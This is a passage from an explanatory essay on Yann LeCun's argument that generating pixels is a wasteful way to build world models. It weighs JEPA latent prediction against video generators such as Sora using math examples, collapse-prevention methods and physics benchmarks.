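# LeCun's argument that generating pixels is a wasteful way to model the world

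## What LeCun claimed about Sora, and what he proposes instead

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment, usually given an action. A robot could use a good world model to test a movement before making it. Researchers disagree about what such a model should predict. Some train networks to generate video of what will happen. Others, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, train networks to predict a representation of the future, which is a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than the list of pixels and leaves out most of the visual detail.

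The disagreement became a public quarrel in February 2024, when OpenAI presented Sora, a system that turns a text prompt into video. OpenAI titled its report "Video generation models as world simulators" and, according to Synthesis AI's *Do Androids Dream?*, placed Sora on a path towards "capable simulators of the physical and digital world". In the same week Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA, a video model built on his rival design. On X, LeCun criticized OpenAI's claim.

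### The posts

In the post that drew headlines, LeCun called modelling the world for action by generating pixels "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as analysis by synthesis, Landymore reports in *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure," Says Meta's Top AI Scientist*. Analysis by synthesis is an old approach to machine vision, in which a program recognises a scene by searching for hidden causes, such as shapes and lighting, from which it could redraw the image. LeCun described it as largely abandoned. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes him calling pixel-level prediction "a terrible idea" for models meant to recognise things or to plan. In a reply to his own post, he saw nothing wrong with generating pixels to make videos, but called it "a losing proposition" as a way to understand how the world works.

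In a separate post about Sora, LeCun argued that generating mostly realistic video does not indicate that a system understands the physical world. VIVE's *Sora's Spark in the World Models Debate* (2024) quotes his reason: there are very many plausible videos, and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed".

LeCun makes three claims here, and they need different evidence. "Wasteful" means that the model spends computing power on detail that nobody acting in the world needs. "Doomed to failure" is a much stronger claim, because a wasteful method can still work with enough computing power. The post about realistic video concerns what such video can show about a model. If the prompt is a glass sliding off a table, a viewer will accept a clip in which the glass shatters or one in which it bounces on a rug. A robot about to nudge the glass needs a prediction for that particular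 glass on that particular floor. A convincing clip doesn't show whether the model could make that prediction, and LeCun doesn't claim it proves the model couldn't.

### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun explained his reasoning at length a few weeks later, in an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He starts from the success of language models. Nobody can predict exactly which word comes next in a text, so a language model instead gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its finite vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model's uncertainty about the next one can be represented by a list of 50,000 numbers that add up to one.

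One second of colour video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second contains 1280 × 720 × 3 × 24 = 66,355,200 numbers, since each pixel needs three, for red, green and blue. If each number can take 256 values, the count of possible clips is about 160 million digits long. No model can list them all and give each a probability. It would need a compact way to describe which clips are likely, and LeCun says "we do not know how to represent distributions over high-dimensional, continuous spaces" in a useful way.

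The size of the number alone doesn't settle the matter. A paragraph of 100 tokens also has far too many possible versions to list (about 10 to the power 470), but language models can write one by handling one token at a time. A video model could in principle handle pixel values the same way, but it would need 66 million steps for each second of video. That is a strong argument that the method is wasteful, but a weaker one that it must fail.

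The kind of detail matters more to LeCun's case. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when a camera pans around a room, a system may guess that there will be a wall and a light. It can't guess the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, because nothing in the earlier frames reveals them. He also gives the example of leaves on a windy day, whose motion is close to random and of no use to a driver passing the tree.

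A small calculation shows what can happen to a model that has to predict such things anyway. Suppose a white ball on a black background is about to roll left or right with equal chance, and the training penalty is the squared error of each pixel. Take a pixel on the left that the ball would cover. Its true value will be 1 if the ball comes and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction *p* then has the expected error

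E(*p*) = ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*²

which is smallest at *p* = ½, where it equals ¼. A firm prediction of 1, or of 0, costs ½ on average. The same sum applies on the right. So the prediction with the lowest error is a half-grey ball in both places, a picture of something that never happens. LeCun ran into this kind of blur in practice. Ten years later the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, still cite his 2016 paper with Michael Mathieu and Camille Couprie on the point.

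But the blur comes from the squared error and from asking for a single answer. A known remedy is to give the network an extra input, called a latent variable, that stands for whatever the earlier frames don't reveal. Changing its value lets the network draw a sharp ball on the left or on the right. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues had worked on video prediction for about ten years, with plain networks and with two older families of generator (GANs and VAEs), and that the latent-variable approach had been "a complete failure essentially".

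He was just as negative about reconstruction as a way to learn good representations. Some of his colleagues at Meta had built the masked autoencoder, which removes patches from an image and trains a network to fill them in. LeCun said the resulting features were poor. He blamed the training task rather than the architecture, because the same architecture learned much better features from labelled images.

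LeCun's failed attempts are serious evidence, but only about the methods he tried. They don't include diffusion, the method behind Sora, which produces sharp samples by removing noise step by step. By 2026 LeCun himself was listing diffusion models among the ways to sample a latent variable. Sora also works on a compressed representation and decodes it into pixels only at the end. A Chinese blog post from the same February, *再写一篇关于sora及世界模型的吧,纯文字* (2024), already objected that this leaves no clear line between the two camps. The half-grey ball explains why one generation of video predictors disappointed, but Sora would draw the ball on one side.

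A further difficulty, which also affects LeCun's own proposal, is that a model that discards detail has to discard the right detail, and unpredictable detail isn't always irrelevant. The leaves are both unpredictable and irrelevant, but the ball is unpredictable and matters more than anything else in the picture to someone trying to catch it. Synthesis AI gives similar examples. The position of the ball in the video game Pong, or the colour of a street light for a self-driving car, takes up very few pixels but can completely change the right action.

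### LeCun's definition and the JEPA recipe

Also in February 2024, LeCun posted a definition of a world model. In the notation that the technical blog post *world models* (2026) adapts from him, it has two parts:

h(t) = Enc(x(t))

s(t+1) = Pred(h(t), s(t), a(t), z(t))

The observation at time t, such as a video frame, is x(t), and the encoder Enc turns it into a representation h(t). The variable s(t) is the current estimate of the state of the world, a(t) is an action under consideration, and z(t) is a latent variable for what nobody can know yet. The predictor Pred uses h(t), s(t), a(t) and z(t) to predict the next state. In the podcast, LeCun adds that the state needs to contain only enough information to plan the action.

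LeCun's example is a dashboard camera. Given the view of the road and a ten-degree turn of the wheel, the model predicts roughly what the camera will show next, at an abstract level. A planner can then run many sequences of actions through the model and choose the one whose predicted end state is closest to the goal. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun notes that they have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s. A generator that turns a prompt into a whole clip doesn't take actions as input, so anyone who wants to plan with it must first add a way to feed them in.

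The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022, is his recipe for training such a model. The slides of a Harvard lecture from March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, lay it out. Call the past and present x and the future y; a training video supplies both. The encoder turns each into a representation. The predictor receives Enc(x), the action a and the latent variable z, and tries to output Enc(y). Training then reduces the distance D between the prediction and the real thing:

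loss = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), a, z))

The model never turns its prediction back into pixels. A representation without the leaves is easier to predict, and because the encoder is trained along with the predictor, it can learn to omit them.

If Enc(y) records which side the ball rolled to and the predictor has no z, the best prediction under a squared distance is again an average, now of two representations. JEPA can avoid this by letting the latent variable z carry the side or by having the encoder drop it. Dropping that kind of detail is fine for leaves but could be disastrous for a ball. LeCun describes the aim of training as extracting as much information as possible while keeping only what is fairly easy to predict, and these aims conflict. The slides also call for a limit on how much information z can hold, since otherwise the predictor could get the whole future from z and ignore x.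 In practice, z is often absent. LeCun (2025) wrote the scheme on a slide with only an observation and an action, and the V-JEPA predictor uses the visible parts of a video and the positions of the hidden ones.

### How to stop the encoder from collapsing

An encoder that is free to discard detail could discard all of it. Suppose it outputs the same list of numbers, c, for every input. The predictor then only has to output c as well, and the loss is D(c, c) = 0, the lowest possible, even though the encoder has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't fail this way, because its target is the video itself, which training can't change.

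In 1993, LeCun published an early remedy, which was to also show the network pairs of different images and push their representations apart. He now advises against such contrastive methods because they scale very badly with the number of dimensions. Two other families of methods have replaced them.

V-JEPA uses distillation, which needs two copies of the encoder. One copy, the student, sees a video with large regions masked out. The other, the teacher, sees the whole video and supplies the target. Training adjusts the student and the predictor and leaves the teacher alone. After each step the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

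teacher ← *m* × teacher + (1 − *m*) × student

with *m* just below 1. Since the error never acts on the target directly, training has no direct way to make the target easier to predict. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, however, so the formula rules nothing out. The method works well in practice, and LeCun conceded on his Harvard slide that "we don't completely understand why it works!"

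The alternative is to penalise collapse explicitly. VICReg, which LeCun developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, adds two terms to the prediction error. A variance term penalises any number in the representation that varies too little from one input to the next. The constant encoder has zero variance, so it is no longer the best solution. An encoder could still satisfy the variance term by repeating one informative number a thousand times, so a covariance term penalises numbers that rise and fall together.

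SIGReg, a later method by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, sets a condition on the whole distribution of representations: across many inputs, they should form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. This is hard to check directly in many dimensions, so the method projects the cloud onto many single directions and tests whether each projection follows a bell curve. A constant encoder fails this test because every projection is a single spike.

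SIGReg also has some theoretical support. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that prediction with Gaussian regularisation recovers a world's hidden variables, up to a linear transformation, if those variables change by a fixed rule plus added noise. For worlds that meet this condition, the result answers the worry about dropping the wrong detail, but it doesn't establish whether street scenes and kitchens meet it.

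### What V-JEPA had shown by February 2024

LeCun had results to support his alternative to Sora. Meta's release announcement, *V-JEPA* (2024), reported that the model improved training and sample efficiency by a factor of 1.5 to 6 over approaches that fill in every missing pixel. Meta's researchers also ran "frozen evaluations", in which they left the trained encoder unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the score depended on what the encoder had already learned from unlabelled video. They used two collections of labelled clips, Kinetics-400 (human activities) and Something-Something-v2 (people handling objects), and gave the classifier 5, 10 or 50 per cent of the labelled examples. V-JEPA beat the earlier video models, and its lead grew as the number of labels fell. Meta highlighted its ability to distinguish someone putting down a pen from someone only pretending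 to.

These results support LeCun's claim that generating pixels is wasteful fairly directly, but they give much less support to his claim that it is "doomed to failure". The tests, which no one ran on Sora, measured recognition of actions in clips up to perhaps ten seconds long, and none required the model to choose an action. V-JEPA was an incomplete world model by LeCun's definition, since its predictor took no action as input, and Meta listed planning as a next step. The tests also kept the encoder frozen, which suits V-JEPA because it was designed to be used that way. Meta's announcement explains that earlier systems relied on retraining the whole network for each task, and a frozen test can't show how V-JEPA compares with them after such retraining.

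### The argument in 2026

LeCun has since hardened his position. In the Brown lecture in April 2026, he said world models should be "action-conditioned predictors in abstract representation space", not world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generation systems. He wrote on a slide that learning by generating the data works great for text but not for "high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data". He also repeated his Harvard advice to abandon generative models.

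LeCun now puts more emphasis on levels of abstraction. A detailed description allows accurate predictions only over a short time, while a coarser one allows predictions further ahead. People don't predict how a machine will behave by modelling its atoms, for example. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how this could be used in science. A network could learn to predict what happens inside a small cube of a physical simulation without computing all of it, and researchers could then apply the network at a far larger scale.

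In September he gave the same lecture at ECCV, a European computer vision conference. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on the keynote, paraphrases him as saying that pixel prediction is a false problem. In the paraphrased example, a camera is pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information.

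This argument recalls the carpet example from 2024, but it relies more on the definition of a world model. If a world model is by definition a predictor in an abstract space, then no video generator can be one, and "doomed to failure" becomes true without any experiment. The question worth testing is whether a model that generates video can support planning as well as one that doesn't, and what resources it would need. The blanket claim that generative prediction doesn't work on video also needs newer evidence than the slide on blur, which cites two papers from 2016.

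LeCun is now building a company around this argument. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years, and he raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for a start-up built on world models. He is executive chairman of the firm, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In an interview with Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, he said it is building general-purpose models for any situation that needs an intelligent system "to run something physical". The Brown slides describe AMI Labs' systems as planning with a world model, so the criticism LeCun made of a competitor as a researcher in 2024 now also supports his own company's product.

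## The case for generating video

### What OpenAI claimed for Sora

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the report that provoked LeCun's posts, is mostly an argument from scale. OpenAI gave Sora no special components for handling space or objects, but certain abilities appeared once it trained the model on enough video. When the virtual camera moves, people and scenery keep their places in three-dimensional space. People and animals often, though not always, persist when they are hidden or leave the frame. A painter's strokes stay on the canvas, and a man who eats a burger leaves bite marks. If the prompt mentions Minecraft, Sora renders the game and controls the player. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and based its hopes for a world simulator on further scaling.

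The report acknowledges that Sora got shattering glass wrong, didn't always show food changing when someone ate it, made objects appear from nowhere, and lost coherence in long clips. The DeepLearning.AI article *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes another error in a clip from OpenAI's showcase, which shows two pirate ships fighting in a cup. The camera moves until the cup's rim is out of frame, and then the rim rises out of the waves.

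All of this evidence comes from clips that OpenAI picked. They show that Sora can keep track of a hidden object, but not how often it does. There is stronger evidence that Sora's samples improved markedly as training went on, because OpenAI compared samples made from the same prompt and the same starting noise.

In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview recorded after the release of Sora 2, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, describes asking the model for a basketball player who makes a free throw. If the simulated player misses, the ball bounces off the backboard most of the time, instead of curving into the hoop to satisfy the prompt. This is better evidence than a good-looking clip, because following the prompt would have required breaking the laws of physics. But it's an anecdote, and rebounds are common in basketball footage. Peebles also said he wouldn't be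 surprised if video alone were enough for a general-purpose world simulator, though he thought it would take at least one more big jump in quality before anyone could run scientific experiments inside one.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora's app, website and programming interface. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora had been using significant computing power, which OpenAI wanted for other things. The research team stayed on to work on world simulation for robotics. The closure is therefore some evidence about the cost of selling video to the public, but very little evidence about whether LeCun was right that the approach is "doomed", since OpenAI kept the part he was criticizing.

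### How diffusion avoids the blur

LeCun's half-grey ball came from training a network to make a single prediction with a squared-error loss. Diffusion models also use a squared-error loss, but their outputs aren't blurry.

The recipe, as Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, starts by spoiling real pictures. Mix a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε:

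x = √α × x₀ + √(1 − α) × ε

When α is close to 1, the picture is nearly clean, and when α is close to 0, it is almost all noise. The network takes x as input and predicts the noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts.

Now shrink the ball example to one number, with x₀ = +1 if the ball rolls right and −1 if it rolls left. The best guess of x₀ under a squared error is still an average, but an average over the futures that fit the noisy value x. For this example it works out as

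tanh(√α × x / (1 − α))

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. Suppose x = 0.5. At α = 0.01 the guess is 0.05, which is practically the half-grey ball. At α = 0.5 it is 0.61, and at α = 0.9 it is above 0.999. The early steps do average the two futures. But the noise always leans slightly one way, and later guesses follow the lean until the ball is firmly on one side. With different starting noise it ends up on the other side, and over many runs a perfectly trained model would draw each side half the time. The noise does the job of LeCun's latent variable z.

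I think this disposes of the blur argument as far as Sora is concerned.

LeCun's point that a generator needs only one plausible sample still holds. A planner has to account for other possible outcomes, and it could estimate their probabilities by sampling. A hundred clips would give the chance of "left" to within about five percentage points, but the planner would need another hundred for every action it evaluates, and the model would have to generate each outcome about as often as it really occurs. This is possible but takes a lot of computation. V-JEPA's predictor, which has no z, gives one prediction and no frequencies.

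### Compressed pixels or abstract states

Sora generates a compressed representation and then decodes it, a method called latent diffusion that is used mainly to save computing power. The image generator FLUX.1 compresses a 256 by 256 colour frame from 196,608 numbers to 16,384, a twelfth as many.

In a blog post on the dispute, Peike Li quotes LeCun as saying there is "no question that world models should perform prediction in latent space". Li concludes that the disagreement is over the decoder, which LeCun regards as wasteful because it makes the model represent details that don't matter. JEPA Wiki's *JEPA vs Alternatives*, a partisan source, calls the representations inside diffusion models "compressed pixels", because a decoder has to be able to restore texture and lighting from them. That's a little too strong, since the compression does lose detail. But the lost detail is what people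 wouldn't notice, and a robot may need some of it.

Some evidence suggests that training on pixels alone produces inferior representations. Saining Xie, who devised the diffusion transformer with Peebles, compared what diffusion models learn with what self-supervised encoders learn, and JEPA Wiki's *Saining Xie interview* quotes him calling the diffusion models' representations "much, much worse". The remedy, called REPA, pushes a generator's internal representations towards those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Xu and colleagues report that this sped up the training of one image generator more than 17 times. They also describe a follow-up study in which the DINOv2 representations helped for about the first 200,000 training steps, made little difference for the next 200,000, and after that could erase detail the generator was learning. DINOv2's representations lack some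 of the information needed to generate a good picture, though a planner may not need that information.

### Xing's argument for keeping the decoder

Xing, Deng and colleagues give the most developed reply to LeCun in *Critiques of World Models* (2025). They agree with him about Sora, and they exclude both it and Google's Veo from their definition of a world model because these systems produce a fixed clip and offer no way to compare alternative actions. They also want prediction to happen in a compressed representation. But they think that in training, the model should have to decode its prediction so that it can be compared with the real next frame.

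Write h for the encoder, f for the predictor and g for the decoder, with o the current observation, a the action and o′ the next observation. The two training penalties are

latent loss = ‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖

generative loss = ‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖

Collapse brings the latent loss to zero but not the generative one, and Xing and colleagues add a theorem. If decoding any state and encoding the picture again gives back the same state to within ε, then

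latent loss ≤ generative loss + ε

So good reconstruction would guarantee good latent prediction, but not the reverse. If the encoder omits a crack in a glass, the omission will never show up in the latent loss, but it will in the decoded picture.

The theorem needs one more assumption about the encoder. By the triangle inequality, the latent loss is at most ε plus the distance between two encoded pictures, the predicted one and the real one. How large that distance is depends on how much the encoder stretches differences between pictures. If it can stretch them by a factor of up to K, the correct bound is

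latent loss ≤ K × generative loss + ε

and the published version holds only if K is at most 1. For a counterexample, take an encoder that multiplies everything by ten and a decoder that divides by ten. The round trip is perfect, so ε = 0, but a pixel error of 0.1 is a latent error of 1.

A useful encoder often has to turn small pixel differences between frames into large differences between their representations. If a white ball covers 16 pixels of a black 256 by 256 frame, leaving it out produces a mean squared error of 16/65,536, or about 0.00024. Getting the brightness of the whole frame wrong by 2 per cent produces an error of 0.0004. A network with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by correcting the brightness than by drawing the ball, even if the ball is the only thing that matters. With enough capacity it would do both, but no amount of capacity makes the leaves predictable.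 The theorem guarantees very little where the generative loss can't get close to zero.

The case against the latent loss also weakens once training includes a remedy for collapse. *CF-JEPA* (2026) lists three in current use: a pretrained encoder, VICReg and SIGReg. The collapse proof applies to the latent loss without any of these remedies. Xing's broader worry still applies. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a "lazy encoder" that satisfies SIGReg by giving different inputs different representations, but keeps only the minimum of physical information. The proposed fix is an extra output trained on easily obtained geometric measurements. This supports Xing's view that a representation needs to be tied to something observable, but the observable doesn't have to be pixels.

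*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to LeCun's argument about unpredictable detail. It derives a bound linking a JEPA's training error to how much worse its plans are than the best ones. The bound contains a trade-off, because a larger representation leaves out less but takes more data to learn. In the paper's validation experiments, predicting in latent space held up better than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable.

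### PAN, a world model with a decoder

Xing's group has built the system it argued for. In *PAN* (2025), Liu, Gu and colleagues take the encoder and predictor from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images and text. The predictor receives the current view and an instruction in plain language, such as to open an oven, and outputs 256 vectors that describe the next state. A 14-billion-parameter video diffusion model then generates the next stretch of video. Training used 8 million short clips, about 4,500 hours in total, and its first stage ran on 960 Nvidia H200 chips.

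The decoder processes two stretches of video at a time and receives the earlier one only with partial noise added. It can't copy fine detail from there, so it has to rely on layout and motion. Liu and colleagues offer this as one of three answers to the charge that generating pixels is wasteful. They also argue that the pixel loss only has to anchor the model, not produce perfect pixels, and that the remedies for collapse require tuning and add complexity.

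PAN scored 58.7 for simulating the effects of actions on WR-Arena, a benchmark developed by a group that overlaps with PAN's own. This was the best result among open models. Its score of 64.1 per cent for consistency over long simulations was higher than those of both the open and commercial systems. When a vision-language model used PAN to try out actions before choosing one, its success rose by 26.7 per cent on open-ended tasks and 23.4 per cent on structured ones, compared with acting without a world model.

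These are good results for a model that generates video, but they don't test Xing's central claim that the pixel loss constantly pushes the encoder to keep whatever matters. The team kept the encoder and the language model frozen throughout, so the pixel loss trained only the decoder and a set of query vectors. PAN's representation of the world comes from earlier training on images and text. The design also takes a lot of compute. The decoder is about twice the size of the model that does the predicting, and PAN can't skip it when simulating several steps, because it feeds its own generated video back into the encoder.

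### Predictions that people can look at

A practical advantage of predicting video is that people can watch the result. The Princeton roboticist Majumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, says he found LeCun's arguments convincing until he worked with Veo. A vision-language model can discard unrealistic videos from a set of predictions and check whether the robot finished the job. Engineers can edit a frame to add an unfamiliar object and see what the model predicts next. The training target is also unambiguous, whereas "predict whatever is predictable" doesn't specify what the model should keep.

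LeCun's planner measures how close a predicted state is to the goal, so it doesn't need a vision-language judge. But someone has to supply the goal as a representation, usually by encoding a picture of the finished job, whereas a vision-language judge can take a goal described in words.

Simulations can also mislead the judge. When Liu and colleagues paired the same planning agent with other world models, some improved its success on certain tasks and reduced it on others. They attribute this to simulations that looked realistic enough to seem helpful but got causes wrong often enough to mislead the planner. Although they are LeCun's opponents, their explanation is very close to his point about realistic video.

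Majumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for another two or three years, but over about five years he would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component, as robots take on longer tasks. The video models he discusses still duplicate objects or make them vanish, and they struggle beyond 20 to 30 seconds.

### Training for both at once

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, ask whether researchers have to choose between generating pixels and predicting representations. They start with a toy world in which each observation is a list of 102 numbers. Two of the numbers are a signal that moves by exactly the chosen action at each step, and the other 100 are noise, redrawn every time. An encoder compresses the list, and separate networks try to recover the signal, rebuild the observation and predict the next representation.

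Training on reconstruction alone did not push the encoder to favour the signal. All 102 numbers vary by nearly the same amount, so an encoder that can keep only ten leaves about 92/102 of the variation unexplained, whichever ten it keeps. The encoder recovered the signal only when the representation was almost as large as the observation, and even then the next representation was no easier to predict than the raw data.

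For prediction alone, Scardecchia and Yang used a contrastive task, in which the network had to pick out the true next observation from a batch of 256. Noise doesn't help with this task, so the encoder kept little besides the signal. With a representation of 100 numbers, the errors on the signal and on the next representation were about a hundred times lower than with reconstruction, but the observation was nearly impossible to recover.

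Training on both objectives gave reconstructions nearly as good as training on reconstruction alone, and the error in predicting the next representation was almost 50 times lower. The representation still contains unpredictable noise, but the error is probably low because it is measured relative to how much the representation varies. An encoder can represent the signal with large numbers and the noise with small ones, so the noise adds little to the error but a decoder can still recover it.

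The robot experiments used real videos of a robot arm. Scardecchia and Yang retrained the FLUX.1 compressor with an added objective and trained a diffusion world model on the resulting representations. They also gave the decoder a past frame, so the representation only had to encode what had changed. The table compares ordinary reconstruction with the version of their recipe that adds latent prediction, much as in a JEPA.

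| Test | Pixel error, reconstruction only | Pixel error, with latent prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot set-up | 14.34 | 14.28 | −0.4% |
| Unfamiliar robot set-ups | 36.15 | 27.54 | −24% |
| End of the longest simulations | 47.93 | 39.08 | −18% |

Across the two harder tests, pixel and perceptual errors fell by 15 to 24 per cent, but on familiar set-ups the pixel error hardly changed. The savings in training and inference also depend on the measure. The new model matched the old one's final perceptual score with over seven times less training, but matched its pixel error with only 1.2 times less. Inference took up to five times less computation because two denoising steps gave better perceptual scores than the old model's ten. With two steps, the pixel error was still slightly worse than the old model's with ten, although a variant trained to infer the robot's action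 from two frames beat the old model on pixel error too.

In a separate experiment with the ordinary decoder, Scardecchia and Yang trained every compressor to the same reconstruction quality and varied only the added objective. They tested what is essentially Xing's generative loss, where the model predicts the next representation, decodes it and is scored against the real next frame. This barely helped, and on unfamiliar set-ups the pixel error was about 1 per cent higher than with reconstruction alone. Latent prediction, LeCun's preferred objective, lowered the error on those set-ups by 14 per cent, but the compressor needed about 35 times as many training updates.

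## What each kind of model learns about physics from video

OpenAI and LeCun disagreed over what Sora's clips showed about physics. Researchers have since tested both kinds of model, but mostly with a different test for each.

One test comes from developmental psychology. Babies tend to look longer at impossible events, so psychologists compare looking times to find out what a baby expects. For a model, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. The model receives the start of a clip and predicts the rest, and its "surprise" is the distance between its prediction and the actual rest of the clip. Given one possible clip and one impossible clip, the model passes if the impossible one produces the higher surprise, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

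The other test gives a generator the start of a filmed experiment and compares its continuation with the rest of the film. V-JEPA can't be tested this way because it produces no video. Outsiders can't run the surprise test on Sora or Veo because they have no access to those models' prediction errors. Even if a model could be tested both ways, the two scores would mean different things. It might reliably identify the impossible clip but be unable to generate the possible one. A generator can also produce a physically possible continuation and still score poorly because the ball in the film rolled the other way.

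### Surprise at impossible events

The best-known result supporting LeCun's argument comes from a Meta paper he co-authored, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). It tested V-JEPA, without any extra training, on three sets of paired clips. V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did barely better than an untrained network, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models don't predict video, so they were asked which clip was impossible.

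V-JEPA was good at detecting objects that vanish or change shape. It showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions or solidity, which involve interactions between objects. It also needed little variety in its training videos. A version trained on 128 hours of different how-to videos, replayed many times, scored above 70 per cent on every property the researchers considered.

With IntPhys nearly solved, an overlapping Meta team built a harder version, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, and objects stay hidden for longer. Scenes come in sets of four clips, so that the same motion is possible in one clip and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path, but not through a brick. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

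| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | | 96.4 |

Most models had about a dozen runs with different settings, and the table shows only the best one. The main part of IntPhys 2 has 506 pairs, so the best of twelve independent runs of random guessing would average about 53.6 per cent. The first V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 score almost exactly that. V-JEPA 2 scored higher than luck would easily explain, and it got 56.4 per cent in a single run on a held-out set. But its accuracy is still much closer to chance than to human accuracy.

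Cosmos-4B came within two points of V-JEPA 2 on the older test, which complicates LeCun's case. Like Sora, Cosmos-4B works on compressed video, so it is the kind of generator he advises against. Garrido and colleagues found a large gap between V-JEPA and one model that predicts raw pixels, but that gap doesn't extend to every model that generates video.

The surprise score can also be misleading. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (November 2026), Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev tested V-JEPA 2 on rendered clips of a sphere falling above either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height, which is impossible over the opening, or kept falling, which is impossible through the platform. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both settings, so the score gave the right result for the opening but the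 wrong one for the platform. This may be because an abrupt stop is harder to predict than a steady fall. A fixed threshold for calling a clip impossible wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible clips.

A high error can therefore reflect something other than broken physics. In the same study, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, and replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually raised it. This doesn't invalidate V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys, which also uses sets of four. A model whose error was merely higher for one kind of motion would score 50 per cent on them.

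### The same test for video generators

The fairest comparison would give generators the surprise test too. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) does this for diffusion models with public weights. It adds the same noise to a possible and an impossible clip and measures how well the model predicts that noise in each. A lower error roughly means the model gives the clip a higher probability, so a model that has learned some physics should have a lower error on the possible clip.

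Yuan and colleagues tested twelve generators on simulated scenes of colliding balls, cloth, water and shadows. The best, Hunyuan T2V, chose the impossible clip over the possible one 43.6 per cent of the time. The worst, AnimateDiff, did so 60.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the impossible clips can be visually simpler and so easier to model.

They also ran the method on the development set of IntPhys, which Garrido and colleagues had used. Hunyuan chose correctly in about 70 per cent of comparisons, and the other eight generators did so in between 49 and 56 per cent. V-JEPA scored far higher, at 98 per cent, but the comparison isn't exact, because the two methods calculate their scores differently and Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that suited each model best. Cosmos, another generator, did much better than these nine,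 at 85 per cent, but V-JEPA's score is still higher than any reported for a generator on this test.

*LikePhys* also reports some results that favour generators. Larger models generally made fewer errors. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 had an average error of 43.8 per cent, against 48.0 for the 1.3-billion version, though the larger CogVideoX was slightly worse than the smaller one. Longer clips also reduced errors. But the aesthetic quality of a model's videos was almost uncorrelated with its physics score (−0.05), which directly supports LeCun's point about realistic video.

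### Continuing a real experiment

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the main test of whether generators can continue a real scene. It uses eight-second videos of 66 experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, each filmed from three angles. A model receives some or all of the first three seconds, depending on what input it accepts, and generates the other five. The score combines how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. Each experiment was filmed twice, and a score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

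The first tests of Sora, Runway, Pika and other generators found that their physical understanding was very limited and had little to do with how realistic their videos looked. Some of the low scores were due to flaws in the test. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 of the films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a rubber duck sitting still on a table, and the generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched it, which ruined the score even though it broke no law of physics.

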